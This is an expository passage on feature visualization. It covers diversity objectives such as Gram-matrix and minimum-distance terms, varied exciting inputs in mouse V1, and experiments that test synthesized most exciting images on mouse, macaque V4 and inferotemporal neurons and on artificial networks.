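Early attempts to get varied images relied on the training photographs. According to *Feature Visualization*, Wei and colleagues recorded a network's activations over the whole training set, sorted them into clusters, and synthesized an image for the centre of each cluster. In *Multifaceted feature visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune instead started separate searches from different kinds of photographs that excite a unit. Gradient ascent tends to climb to the nearest peak in the unit's activation, so a search that starts from a photograph of a car should produce an image of a car if the unit has a separate peak there.

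Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert judge that this method had limited success. It can start only from facets (distinct types of image that excite the unit) that appear in the photographs. Nothing keeps the searches from converging, so two different starting points may lead to the same image.

A small irregularity in a complex cell is enough to cause this. Suppose the cell's response at phase φ, as a fraction of its maximum, is 0.9 + 0.1 cos φ. The response never falls below 0.8, so the cell responds well to every phase. But the slope is zero only at the peak (φ = 0) and the lowest point (φ = 180°), so a search from almost any starting phase ends at φ = 0.

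*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the problem on a simulated complex cell. Following Hubel and Wiesel's account, the cell pools the outputs of several simple cells with different preferred phases, but the pooling is slightly uneven. The cell's response stayed above 80% of its maximum at every phase, yet four of six searches ended on the same image. Repeating an ordinary search can therefore miss an invariance almost completely.

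### Rewarding differences between images

The alternative is to optimize several images together and add a diversity term to the objective. The version in *Feature Visualization* borrows the Gram matrix from artistic style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another. If a_i(p) is the activation of channel i at position p, the matrix has the entries

G_ij = Σ_p a_i(p)·a_j(p).

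Each entry measures how strongly two channels are active in the same places. Write g_a for the entries of image a's matrix, laid out as one long list. The diversity term is

C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (g_a·g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖),

which is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between all pairs of images. The search maximizes C together with the usual activation.

Take a layer with two channels and two positions. In image A, channel 1 has the activations (2, 0) and channel 2 has (0, 1). Then G₁₁ = 4, G₂₂ = 1 and the two remaining entries are 0, so g_A = (4, 0, 0, 1). In image B, channel 1 has (1, 0) and channel 2 has (0, 2), which gives g_B = (1, 0, 0, 4). Their cosine similarity is

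(4·1 + 1·4) / (√17·√17) = 8/17 ≈ 0.47.

The double sum counts the pair twice, so C is about −0.94. Two copies of image A would have a similarity of 1 and a C of −2, so the search raises C by about 1.06 by replacing one copy with B.

Swapping the two positions in image A, so that channel 1 has (0, 2) and channel 2 has (1, 0), leaves the Gram matrix unchanged because the matrix sums over positions. The term therefore doesn't reward moving a pattern, and shifting the stripes of a texture would hardly change it. This makes it useful for finding different textures or objects, such as the several types of ball that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found for one unit in a higher layer, but poor for discovering that a unit's response doesn't depend on where the stripes lie.

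#### Counting only the closest pair

Cadena and colleagues wanted to find invariances of exactly that kind. They maximize

Σᵢ f(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ·min d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where P(x) is the probability of an image under PixelCNN++, a model of natural images, and α sets the weight of this prior. The distance d compares the activations that two images produce in the layer just before the target, position by position. The minimum runs over all pairs, so only the two most similar images count at any moment. The search pushes them apart until another pair becomes the closest.

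Cadena and colleagues chose the minimum distance because a large average distance doesn't guarantee good coverage. In the energy model, images with a contrast of 1 and different phases lie on a circle of radius 1. Six images spaced evenly around it have a minimum distance of 1. If three are at one phase and three at the opposite phase, the minimum falls to 0, but the average squared distance is 2.4 in both cases. They also argue that the two clusters would maximize the average distance. That isn't true of ordinary pixel distance, which averages 1.49 for the even spacing and 1.20 for the clusters. But the clusters show only two phases and still reach 80% of the best average, so maximizing the average only weakly discourages duplicates. The Gram term has the same weakness because it adds up all pairs.

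A larger λ makes the images differ more but lowers activation. Cadena and colleagues tried eleven values, each double the last, from 0.02 to 20.48. For each unit, they kept the largest λ at which the average activation stayed above 80% of the maximum for the simulated complex cell, or 90% for real networks. With a suitable λ, the six images for the simulated cell spread evenly over all phases.

The optimization also targeted a single unit rather than a whole channel. A channel objective repeats its pattern across the image, so the result looks shift-invariant even if no single unit is. One unit responded most strongly to a circular pattern at the top right of its receptive field, with rays pointing down and to the left, but an image made to excite that unit's whole channel showed only a field of oriented edges.

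### Invariances in early network layers

Cadena and colleagues applied the method to VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet. They could at least double the minimum distance between images for all 256 channels in layer conv3_1 while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum. For some channels, the distance grew a hundredfold. Such large increases may partly reflect a small starting distance, because ordinary searches that end on nearly the same image leave a distance close to zero. A network of the same design with random weights showed much less invariance by the same normalized measure, so training must produce most of it.

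The units were invariant to different changes in the image. One responded to a dark grid on a brighter background regardless of the lines' position or orientation. Another responded only when a circular shape was in the lower half of its receptive field, but the shape's size and colour could vary. Cadena and colleagues call the first a texture detector and the second a shape detector, and see the two types as the ends of a continuous range.

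To measure where a unit lies on that range, they synthesized a picture twice as wide and high as the receptive field, so that crops from all parts of it would excite the unit on average. They then divided the average response to these crops by the response to the varied images. The ratio is high for a texture detector, because any piece of the right texture excites it, and low for a shape detector.

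In the early layers of ResNet-50, Cadena and colleagues found less diversity at the same 90% threshold and practically no units that responded equally well to any crop of a texture. The two networks classify photographs about equally accurately, so training on the same task doesn't determine which invariances a network learns.

They also tried the method on a three-layer model of monkey V1 neurons, where it recovered simple and complex cells. Since they saw no other invariances, they concluded that V1 cells probably have no other major ones. That is a strong conclusion, because the method can find only invariances the fitted model has learned, and they did not show the images to the monkeys.

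### Varied exciting inputs in mouse V1

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to living neurons. They call the images varied exciting inputs (VEIs). In their preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, they called them diverse exciting inputs (DEIs).

The starting point is a neuron's MEI, computed on an encoding model of the kind that Walker and colleagues used. The computer makes 20 copies, adds different noise to each, and minimizes

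L = (1/n) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r_MEI, 0) − λ·min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ),

where n is 20, rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, and r_MEI is the predicted response to the MEI. The distance d is the ordinary pixel distance inside a mask that covers the MEI, which serves as an estimate of the receptive field. Changes outside the mask earn nothing.

The first term penalizes an image only if its predicted response is below 85% of the MEI's response. An image at 75%, for example, adds 0.10 to the sum. Once an image reaches 85%, making it more exciting doesn't reduce the penalty further, so the search can use any remaining freedom to make the images differ. In the objective of Cadena and colleagues, by contrast, more activation always improves the score.

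The rule for choosing λ is also stricter. Ding and colleagues take the largest λ at which even the weakest of the 20 images reaches 85%. With a threshold on the average, a set can pass even if one image is weak. For example, five images at 100% of the maximum and one at 45% average about 91%, which would pass the 90% test.

| | *Feature Visualization* | Cadena and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
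|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Mostly channels | Single units | Single neurons, through an encoding model |
| Measure of difference | Cosine similarity of Gram matrices | Distance between activations in the preceding layer | Pixel distance inside the MEI's mask |
| Pairs that count | All | The closest | The closest |
| Response required | No floor listed | Average of at least 90% of the maximum in networks | At least 85% of the MEI's predicted response for every image |
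| Starting images | Random noise | White noise | The MEI plus noise |

The 85% threshold comes from simulated complex cells. In the preprint, Ding and colleagues explain that these cells respond to their preferred stripes at every phase with at least 85% of their maximum response, so a higher threshold could miss part of the invariance. The threshold is a compromise, and nothing suggests that real neurons have a natural boundary at that level.

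As expected, the method produced nearly identical images for simulated simple cells and stripes in many phases for simulated complex cells. Ding and colleagues used these two cases to define a diversity index, the average distance between a neuron's images, rescaled so that an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. The 10,228 mouse neurons they examined covered a continuous range between these values.

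For many of the neurons, one part of the image stayed nearly constant across the VEIs, while the other part looked like different crops of a single texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance, and neither classical type has it. They note that it resembles high-low-frequency detectors, units in artificial networks that respond to fine patterns on one side of the receptive field and coarse patterns on the other.

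#### Showing the images to the mice

The main test covered 500 neurons in eight mice, mostly neurons with high diversity indices. Ding and colleagues showed each neuron's 20 VEIs once each and its MEI 20 times. On average, the VEIs evoked 75% (± 3 percentage points) of the response to the MEI, a statistically significant shortfall from the predicted 85%.

In two of the mice, Ding and colleagues also tested individual images, showing ten VEIs per neuron 20 times each. Of 1,490 images, 274 (18.4%) evoked a response significantly below 85% of the MEI's, or 3.0% after correction for multiple comparisons. The rest may also have fallen short of 85%, because 20 noisy responses often fail to reveal a moderate shortfall. They therefore calculated the true response that would produce significant results in 18.4% of tests, which was 64% to 73% of the response to the MEI.

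This shortfall is expected, given the objective. The search looks for changes that increase the distance without lowering the model's predicted response. If the model has failed to learn that a change reduces a neuron's response, the search tends to include that change, and the real response drops while the prediction stays the same.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether any image this close to the MEI would evoke as strong a response as the VEIs. They made control images by changing the MEI in random directions, and selected others from more than 40 million patches of photographs. All the controls were closer to the MEI in pixel distance than any of the VEIs. In 318 neurons from five mice, the randomly changed images evoked 55% of the response to the VEIs, and the photographic patches evoked 63%. Whether a neuron tolerates a change to its MEI therefore depends on the kind of change as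 well as its size.

Mouse vision is coarse, so Ding and colleagues also checked whether the mice could see the differences between the images. They trained a classifier to distinguish two VEIs of the same neuron using the responses of the whole recorded population. For the median neuron, it was right in 80% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. Information distinguishing the images had therefore reached V1, even though the target neuron responded strongly to both.

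#### Testing the explanation

The 20 images suggest a rule for making more, which allows a harder test than showing the same images again. Ding and colleagues write the rule as

VEI = m_V·T + m_F·MEI.

The mask m_V selects the variable part of the receptive field, m_F selects the fixed part, and T is a crop from a texture optimized for the neuron. The variable part was identified as the pixels that differed most across the original VEIs.

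Images made by this rule evoked 86% of the response to the original VEIs. Images with texture filling the whole receptive field, as one would make for a neuron that tolerates shifts everywhere, evoked only 31%. Replacing the fixed part with random patches of photographs reduced the response to 55%, and using another neuron's texture in the variable part reduced it to 74%. This is partly a prediction test, because the rule predicted responses to images outside the original set. But all of these images resemble the neuron's preferred ones, so the test provides little evidence about responses to photographs in general.

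Errors in the recordings could look like invariance. If the fluorescence of two neighbouring cells mixes, the combined signal will respond to both cells' preferred patterns. If the model misjudges where the mouse is looking, the neuron's response will seem unaffected by small shifts in the image. Ding and colleagues repeated the analysis on electrode recordings and found similar indices, and models trained on trials with different amounts of eye movement gave stable VEIs. In the preprint, they also report that electrode signals known to combine several cells scored higher on both diversity and bipartite invariance, so mixing can inflate the result. However, among signals that the sorting software attributed to single cells, the scores did not rise with a standard measure of contamination.

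### What a diversity term can add

A diversity term rewards any difference between images, so, like a learned prior, it can add features that the target doesn't respond to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that it can put unrelated things such as eyes into an image, and that the images may differ in unnatural ways. For the unit that responds to balls, the method didn't cleanly separate different kinds of ball, such as footballs and tennis balls, into different images.

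Comparing the images can show that a feature is unnecessary. If eyes appear in only one of four images that excite a unit strongly, they are not necessary for a strong response. The images alone don't show whether the eyes still contribute to it. For a network unit, a researcher can easily check by painting over the eyes and computing the activation again. Ding and colleagues did a similar test in mice by blanking out either the fixed or the variable part of the MEI. Neurons responded at 74% of their usual level without the fixed part and at 33% without the variable part, so both parts contribute.

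The floor keeps the search from adding variety through images that barely excite the target. In an artificial network it applies to the target's actual response, but with an encoding model it applies only to the predicted response, so the test on the animal has to catch the model's errors. Neither the floor nor the test can show whether the animal would ever encounter the differences between the images. To check this, Ding and colleagues used the model to search 41 million patches of photographs. Only 0.006% reached 85% of the MEI's predicted response, and only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such patches. Those patches closely resembled the VEIs but varied less, so the synthesized sets probably include some variation that is rare in photographs.

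A high floor can also hide a unit's weaker preferences. Suppose cats excite a unit fully and cars excite it at 70% of that level. A set in which every image must reach 85% would show only cats, and the unit would look more coherent than it is. Starting from the MEI adds to this risk, because a separate peak may be too far away for the search to find. Ding and colleagues got similar sets when they started some searches from white noise, when they used a differently designed encoding model, and when they measured difference by the predicted responses of the whole population instead of by pixels. These checks make the invariances more credible, but they can't reveal a second preference that lies below the floor.

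### Why MEIs barely changed with the starting image

Ding and colleagues found many neurons whose responses tolerate substantial changes to the image, while Walker and colleagues found that a neuron's MEI was nearly the same whichever image the optimization started from. These results are easier to reconcile than they seem, even though both groups recorded from mouse V1 and used nearly the same model.

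A search for the maximum continues as long as any improvement remains, however slight. For the uneven complex cell, such searches can agree on a single image even when every other phase evokes at least 80% of the maximum response. Agreement between MEIs is therefore evidence of a single highest point, but it provides almost no information about how steeply the response falls away from that point. A VEI search allows the predicted response to drop by 15% and looks for how far the image can change within that limit.

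The neurons also differed, because Walker and colleagues used a selection rule that tends to exclude complex cells. Ding and colleagues set thresholds only for reliability and for the accuracy of their network model. In all but one mouse, about 79% of neurons passed. For most of the tests on animals, they then favoured neurons with high diversity indices, so those tests overrepresent invariant cells, which the selection by Walker and colleagues probably underrepresented. Ding and colleagues report that their findings also held in a further test on neurons drawn at random from all those that had passed the thresholds.

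The difference in objectives alone could explain the disagreement. Running the VEI search on the 150 neurons per mouse that Walker and colleagues chose could show how much the selection of neurons contributed. Low diversity indices would mean that the neurons' stable MEIs reflect a real lack of invariance, while high indices would mean that the searches agreed mainly because they looked only for the maximum.

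## Testing synthesized images on living neurons

The most exciting inputs (MEIs) of mouse and macaque neurons maximize the response an encoding model predicts, so checking whether a neuron responds as predicted requires showing the image to the animal and recording from that neuron. The test can mislead if the experimenter records from the wrong cell, or if the control images are so weak that almost any pattern in the right place would excite the neuron more.

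### Finding the same cell again

Each MEI belongs to a single neuron, which the researchers have to find again among thousands of similar cells. Walker and colleagues recorded through a small window in the mouse's skull. They kept the window's angle and sideways position under the microscope the same each day, so they only had to adjust the depth. They also took a detailed three-dimensional image of the tissue each day. A computer aligned the recording with this image, estimated the centre of every cell, and paired each target neuron with the nearest cell from the other day's recording. They repeated the pairing with several of these images and kept the most frequent match.

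The nearest cell on another day could still be a neighbour of the original neuron, so the researchers also showed the same set of photographs on different days. Paired cells responded to the photographs much more like each other than like other cells, as expected if each pair is the same neuron.

The screen also has to return to the same place for each session, so the researchers first flashed dark dots at 100 positions to locate the combined receptive field of the recorded area. They then centred the monitor on this field to within about 2.5 degrees of visual angle. Given the size and distance of their screen, one pixel of a 64 by 36 image covers about 3.3 degrees at the centre, so the error is less than a pixel. Eye movements during the test still shift every image on the retina, including the controls, though a small shift probably matters more for a finely detailed image.

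An electrode left in the brain between sessions stays at the same site, but it may pick up different cells from one day to the next. Bashivan and colleagues therefore showed their monkeys the same 25 naturalistic images every day. They kept a V4 site only if its responses to those images correlated at 0.8 or higher between days, and excluded 12 sites whose responses had changed. They also used the images to put each site's responses on a common scale, subtracting its average response to the set and dividing by the standard deviation of those responses, so that a general rise or fall in firing would not look like an effect of the new images.

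In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026) used temporary probes and could not return to the same cells on another day. They therefore completed the whole inception loop in one day, making MEIs only for the six best-predicted neurons. They matched neurons between the two recordings by the shape of their electrical impulses and by their responses to the same photographs.

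### Repeats, order and statistics

To compare MEIs with linear receptive fields, Walker and colleagues showed 150 of each, 20 times per image. They also showed 100 photographs ten times each to measure reliability. At their rate, these 7,000 presentations would take about an hour and three quarters. All the synthesized images had the same mean luminance and RMS contrast, and they appeared in random order.

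Mixing the images matters because a neuron's responsiveness changes during a session. Ponce and colleagues recorded from a neuron in the monkey inferotemporal cortex during an XDream search and showed the monkey a fixed set of reference pictures throughout. The neuron's response to those pictures fell by about 15 spikes per second over the experiment, while its response to the synthetic images rose by about 51. If the reference pictures had appeared only at the start, the neuron's fatigue would have hidden part of the synthetic images' gain.

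Even with 20 repeats, a modest difference can be hard to detect in a single neuron. Suppose an MEI evokes 20 spikes on average, a control evokes 18, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The difference between the two measured averages has a standard error of about 1.4 spikes, so a true advantage of 2 spikes would usually not be statistically significant, though an advantage of 4 usually would be. Spike counts from real neurons often vary more than a Poisson distribution would produce.

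Walker and colleagues therefore tested each neuron with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages while allowing for different amounts of noise in each. Across neurons, they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences consistently favored the MEI. At the usual 5% threshold, about 2.5% of neurons (about 19 out of 750, or 4 out of 150) would show a significant preference for the control even if no neuron had any preference.

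### Four controls in mouse V1

The table gives the number of neurons in each comparison. All four overall differences were highly significant.

| Control image | Neurons tested | Stronger average response to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750, in five mice | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150, in one mouse | 131 | 93 | 2 |
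| Best masked photograph | 150, in the same mouse | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, unmasked | 150, in the same mouse | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The linear receptive field was a control for the possibility that these neurons are simple linear filters and that the extra detail in the MEIs is noise. If so, the receptive field would drive each neuron more strongly than any other image of the same contrast, including the MEI. Instead, 76% of the neurons responded more strongly to the MEI, and only 10 responded significantly more strongly to the receptive field, fewer than the 19 expected by chance. However, Walker and colleagues had selected neurons for which the nonlinear model had a large advantage, so the 76% does not describe mouse V1 as a whole.

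An MEI might also excite a neuron more than its receptive field does because the receptive field is a poor estimate, blurred by the procedure that produced it. A Gabor pattern avoids that problem because a formula generates it. The researchers varied its horizontal and vertical position, size, orientation, stripe width and phase, ran every combination on a grid of values through the encoding model, and kept the pattern with the highest predicted response. The Gabor is also the best stimulus for the energy model of complex cells, so this control covers the standard nonlinear account of V1. Ninety-three neurons responded significantly more strongly to the MEI, and 2 responded significantly more strongly to the Gabor. However, all the Gabors had round outlines, and an elongated patch of stripes, which suits many V1 cells, might have done somewhat better.

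The researchers used photographs to test another possible explanation, that neurons respond well to many kinds of natural detail and that a stripe pattern or a smooth receptive field is too plain to compete. To find natural images that might evoke strong responses, they searched 5,000 photographs they had not used before. They cropped each photograph with a mask that matched the size and position of the neuron's MEI, and adjusted the photograph's brightness and contrast. To make the mask, they outlined the MEI's most active pixels, softened the edge, and shrank the outline step by step until the part inside evoked less than 90% of the full MEI's predicted response.

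The model predicted that, on average, only 1.6% of masked photographs would evoke more than half the response to the MEI, and only 0.04%, or 2 in 5,000, would evoke more than three quarters of it, so random photographs would have been easy to beat. The best photographs closely resembled the MEIs, and the results were closer than with the Gabors. The 11 neurons that significantly preferred their photograph are more than the 4 expected by chance, so for at least some of them, the MEI was probably not the most exciting image.

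Masking could have weakened responses to the photographs by removing surroundings that help the neuron respond, so the researchers also showed each selected photograph in full. The MEI still evoked the stronger response in 102 of 150 neurons. This was fewer neurons than with the masked photographs, but the MEI's advantage was significant in more neurons. This suggests that the surroundings lowered the response in some neurons and raised it in others, though the two comparisons came from separate recording sessions with different noise.

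The last three controls each rely on one session in a single mouse. They also use the model that generated the MEI to select the best Gabor and the best photograph for each neuron. If the model predicts a neuron's responses poorly, the experiment may have left out the photograph that would excite it most. But such errors also work against the MEI, because its search covered every possible image and so had far more opportunity to find one whose response the model overestimates.

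#### Images made for other neurons

The experiment measured each neuron's responses to its own MEI and to those of the other 149 neurons, which controlled for the possibility that an MEI is just a strong stimulus for V1 cells in general. Neurons usually responded most strongly to their own MEIs, and few of the other images raised their responses above baseline.

These responses also show how well the model predicts reactions to images unlike its training photographs. Across the 750 neurons, the correlation between predicted and observed responses to the MEIs averaged 0.68, and in one example neuron it was 0.89. That is good performance for noisy cells. However, when most images evoke almost no response, a few strong responses can dominate the correlation, making it a weaker measure of how well the model ranks the many weak images.

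### Sites and single neurons in macaque V4

In their 2018 report, Bashivan and colleagues counted a "stretch" image as successful if it drove a monkey V4 site beyond the site's highest response to any of 640 naturalistic images. At least one of five synthesized images did so for 29 of 45 sites in one monkey and 12 of 17 in the other, or 66% of all sites. Excluding the three sites for which the search had found no promising image raises the figure to 69%. For 54 of the 62 sites (87%), an image drove the site to at least 95% of its highest response to the naturalistic images.

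The "one-hot" images, which were also meant to keep the other sites quiet, did less well. With one attempt per site instead of five, they exceeded the target's natural maximum at 14 and 5 sites, or 31% of the total, and reached 95% of it at 53% of sites. But in the examples shown, the neighbours responded less to the one-hot images than to the stretch images. An image that just had higher contrast would tend to excite all the sites, so the neighbours' weaker responses are evidence that the synthesized patterns were specific to the target.

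Contrast may still have contributed to the stretch results, because the 2018 report doesn't describe matching contrast between synthesized and naturalistic images. The experiment also used the same 640 control images for every site, with no wider search for images that suited a particular site. These controls were a weaker comparison than the best masked photographs in the mouse experiments. In the later version, published in *Science*, Bashivan and colleagues again report driving V4 sites beyond naturally occurring levels and partly independent control of whole populations. They describe this control as not yet perfect and expect more accurate models to make it more accurate.

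An image made for an electrode site may combine patterns that excite different cells near the electrode. If the image has both curves and dots, one neuron may prefer the combination, or one may prefer curves and its neighbour dots. Willeke and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by separating the impulses of individual neurons. Their controls were also stricter. For each neuron, they used the model to search 5,000 new photographs for the seven most exciting crops, which they matched to the MEI in size, position and contrast.

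The experiment tested 55 neurons over 24 sessions in one monkey, showing each image 20 times. The MEIs evoked stronger responses than the seven crops did, and both evoked stronger responses than images made or chosen for other neurons. These differences were statistically very reliable. However, the comparison with the crops appears to use the average response to all seven, which is easier to exceed than the response to the best one.

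The model's predictions correlated at 0.61 with the neurons' average responses, both for ordinary test photographs and for the MEIs and control crops. Accuracy varied more between neurons for the MEIs and crops, with a standard deviation of 0.20 compared with 0.11 for the photographs. Correlation doesn't measure overall scale, so if a model predicts 20, 40 and 60 spikes and the neuron fires 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is double the actual count. Willeke and colleagues found mismatches in the absolute firing rates of some neurons, which they attribute to slow drift.

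The 55 neurons are a favourable sample because they come from the six best-predicted neurons of each session. The 24 sessions would give 144 such neurons, so more than half apparently dropped out, perhaps because the researchers could not match them between recordings. The main conclusions rest on far more cells. Willeke and colleagues recorded 1,224 V4 neurons in the two monkeys and used the MEIs of 889 to look for groups with similar preferences. They found 17 groups, including some whose MEIs resemble eyes, grids or fur.

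Neurons recorded along the same probe also tended to have similar MEIs. Twenty-five people saw nine MEIs from one session beside nine from different sessions, and on average they picked the single-session set as more consistent 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The animal test supports the individual MEIs behind this result for at most 6% of the neurons. It also cannot show whether similar MEIs reflect similar cells or a shared tendency of the model. In its published assessment, *eLife*, the journal that reviewed the work, calls the evidence generally solid and asks for more controls on these points.

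In some recent work, researchers synthesized the most and least exciting images for neurons in macaque V1 and V4 but did not record the neurons' responses to those images. They first checked their models against recorded responses to 75 test photographs. For neurons that respond to most pictures to some degree, the photograph with the highest predicted response evoked a strong response, and the one with the lowest pushed firing below its resting level. For highly selective neurons, which hardly respond to most pictures, the model could not identify the photograph that evoked the weakest response. The researchers then showed the synthesized images to separately trained models, which also predicted extreme responses. These checks make it less likely that the images' predicted effects come from a quirk of one model, but they do not establish whether the images would excite or suppress the neurons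 themselves.

### Evolved images in inferotemporal cortex

XDream tests every image on the neuron during the search, so experimenters don't need to find the same neuron again afterwards. Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments at sites in the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys. Each generation mixed 40 synthetic images with 40 presentations of reference pictures, which included faces, bodies, places and line drawings. The response to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of the 46 experiments, by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the monkey. Responses to the reference pictures changed little or fell slightly.

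Comparing responses to synthetic images and reference pictures is a stricter test than checking whether responses rise during the search, since the search starts from blurry grey textures that excite most of these neurons weakly. Ponce and colleagues compared the strongest response to any synthetic image with the strongest response to any reference picture. They found a significant difference in 25 experiments, and the synthetic image produced the stronger response in 24 of them. The remaining 21 experiments showed no clear difference, so the search often matched the best reference picture without detectably exceeding it. The researchers showed both kinds of image the same number of times, so chance bursts of spikes were equally likely to raise either maximum. However, they do not describe matching the images for contrast or colour, and differences in either could account for part of the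 advantage.

Chance can still inflate the responses recorded during a search. Two days after one neuron's search, Ponce and colleagues recorded its responses to 2,550 natural pictures and the best synthetic image from each of 210 generations, presenting each image 10 to 12 times. Images from late generations again evoked stronger responses than those from early ones, so the gains during the search were not due to chance alone.

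The one site where a natural picture won responded best to photographs of an animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown, whom the monkeys saw daily. On average, these photographs evoked only 4 more spikes per second than the synthetic images, or 3.7% of the site's maximum. The search used no pictures of the worker, but it produced an image with some resemblance to the same figure. It thus partly recovered a preference that a collection of pictures without the worker would have missed.

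Ponce and colleagues also tested the method in V1, where gratings provide an independent measure of a cell's preferred orientation. Responses rose in all six experiments. The mix of orientations in the part of the image that fell on the receptive field had an average correlation of 0.59 with the site's responses to gratings of different orientations, compared with 0.01 after shuffling. This supports the idea that the search finds real preferences, although orientation is much simpler than what inferotemporal neurons prefer.

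When the average response of a whole electrode array guided the search, firing increased at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the sites in three monkeys. This goal is easier than one-hot control because the sites can respond together, and neighbouring sites often respond most strongly to similar images.

A further experiment tested whether the ranking of images by a neuron's response stayed the same when the images were resized, moved or rotated. The ranking of three photographs was more stable than the ranking of three evolved images. Ponce and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons are less tolerant of changes to the images that excite them most, but the choice of images could also explain it. The photographs ranged from very similar to very dissimilar to the evolved image, so the neuron's responses to them probably differed widely. The evolved images all came from the final generation, and if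 they evoked nearly equal responses, noise alone could have reversed their order.

### Whether a stronger image exists

A synthesized image can excite a neuron more than every control without being the most exciting image possible. Suppose a model predicts 50 spikes for image A and 40 for image B, but the neuron would actually fire 35 and 45. The search selects A. Testing A on the animal can reveal that it evokes 35 spikes instead of 50, though it may still excite the neuron more than all the controls. The experimenters never show B, so they miss its stronger response. Activation tests therefore reveal a model's overestimates much more readily than its underestimates.

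Ponce and colleagues found both kinds of error at two inferotemporal sites in one monkey. While evolving images for these sites, they recorded responses to photographs and fit a model to those responses using AlexNet's fc6 features. They then synthesized images on the model, either by optimizing pixels, with or without jitter, or by searching the codes of the XDream generator. In a new session, they compared these images with the evolved images and with the best and worst photographs, showing each of 1,418 images 25 to 36 times.

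The evolved images excited the neurons significantly more than the images made using the model. The model predicted responses to photographs reasonably well, but it overestimated responses to its own images and underestimated responses to the evolved ones, so a search using it would have missed images that excited the neurons more. The fitted model was fairly simple, and the encoding models for V1 and V4 may come closer to the true maximum. However, good predictions on photographs don't guarantee that they will.

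The evolved images may not be the best possible either. Ponce and colleagues found that searches for the same neuron on different days produced images that shared some features and differed in others. They consider it unclear whether the method finds a global maximum, or whether such neurons have a single best image. For MEIs, Walker and colleagues ran the inception loop only once, and they suggest repeating it with images similar to the first MEI. New recordings around the predicted peak would correct the model where its errors matter most, but a quite different and stronger image could still lie outside the region tested.

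### Predicting responses to other images

A prediction test requires a rule for using the synthesized image to predict the neuron's response to a new image. The simplest rule uses the MEI as a linear filter and scores a photograph by its dot product with the MEI.

Walker and colleagues applied this rule to 100 test photographs and repeated it with the linear receptive field in place of the MEI. They then compared both sets of scores with the neuron's recorded responses using Spearman's correlation. Because this measure depends only on the rank order of the photographs, they did not need to estimate the nonlinear function that turns a score into a firing rate. The receptive fields predicted the responses better, even though the MEIs excited the same neurons more.

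A neuron with two inputs shows how this can happen. Let each pixel be bright (1) or dark (−1), and let the response be

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 + x₁ + x₁x₂.

The four possible images (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) evoke responses of 4, 2, 0 and 2. On average, brightening the first pixel raises the response and brightening the second has no effect, so the linear receptive field is (1, 0). Scaled to the contrast of the four images, it becomes (1.41, 0) and evokes a response of 3.41. The image (1, 1) evokes 4, which is close to the maximum at that contrast, because the product x₁x₂ also raises the response.

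Used as a filter, the receptive field gives the four images scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1, which have a correlation of 0.71 with the responses. The more exciting image, used the same way, gives scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2, which have a correlation of 0.5. Its correlation is lower because it always gives the second pixel the same weight, although a bright second pixel helps only when the first is also bright.

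Another analysis supports this explanation for the real neurons. Walker and colleagues fitted a linear-nonlinear model to their network's predicted responses, and the receptive fields were virtually identical to those fitted to the animals' responses. The network therefore contains the same linear part as the simpler model, and the MEIs' extra effect comes from the nonlinear part, which is lost when an MEI is used as a linear filter. A poor score on this test shows that the linear rule is unsuitable, and a better rule might extract more from the same image.

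Ponce and colleagues compared pictures by features instead of pixels, measuring similarity as the correlation between two pictures' fc6 features in AlexNet. After an evolution experiment, they compared the evolved image with a collection of about 60,000 or 100,300 pictures, depending on the experiment. They selected the 10 most similar, 10 from the middle of the ranking and the 10 least similar, and showed them while recording from the same site in the same session. For one example neuron, the 100 most similar pictures had an average fc6 correlation of 0.38 with the evolved image, compared with 0.06 for the middle group and −0.14 for the least similar.

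Those correlations compare images with one another. To measure how the neurons' responses changed, Ponce and colleagues fitted a straight line across the three groups and reported its slope. They ran three or four experiments in each of three monkeys, and the median slope for each monkey was between −5.7 and −21.1 spikes per second. At the steepest of these slopes, a site would respond with about 42 fewer spikes per second to the least similar pictures than to the most similar ones. The evolved images evoked the strongest responses.

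The evolved image therefore carries information about responses to pictures not used in the search. The test is coarse, however, because it compares groups from widely separated parts of the ranking. For a neuron that responds most strongly to animals, the most similar pictures showed cats, dogs and monkeys, while the least similar showed places, straight-edged textures and objects with long contours. A rule based only on whether a picture showed an animal might have predicted the difference about as well. Ponce and colleagues do not claim that fc6 is the best description of these neurons. A harder test would use only pictures of animals, with features varying in similarity to those of the evolved image, and check whether the more similar pictures still drew stronger responses.

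## Testing feature visualizations on artificial networks

The search that produces a feature visualization also gives the unit's exact activation, so researchers don't need the new measurement that a neuron would require. Comparing that activation with those produced by photographs takes little more work. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, made this comparison part of the synthesis. They record the highest activation that any photograph in their dataset produces, synthesize images without a diversity term, and confirm that these images exceed it. Then they look for the largest diversity weight at which the images still match the best photograph's activation. They start at a weight of 1, multiply by ten until the images fall short, and halve the remaining interval six times. If a weight of 100 works and 1,000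 fails, six halvings narrow the gap from 900 to about 14. Because the procedure discards images that fall short, the ones it keeps always activate the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph.

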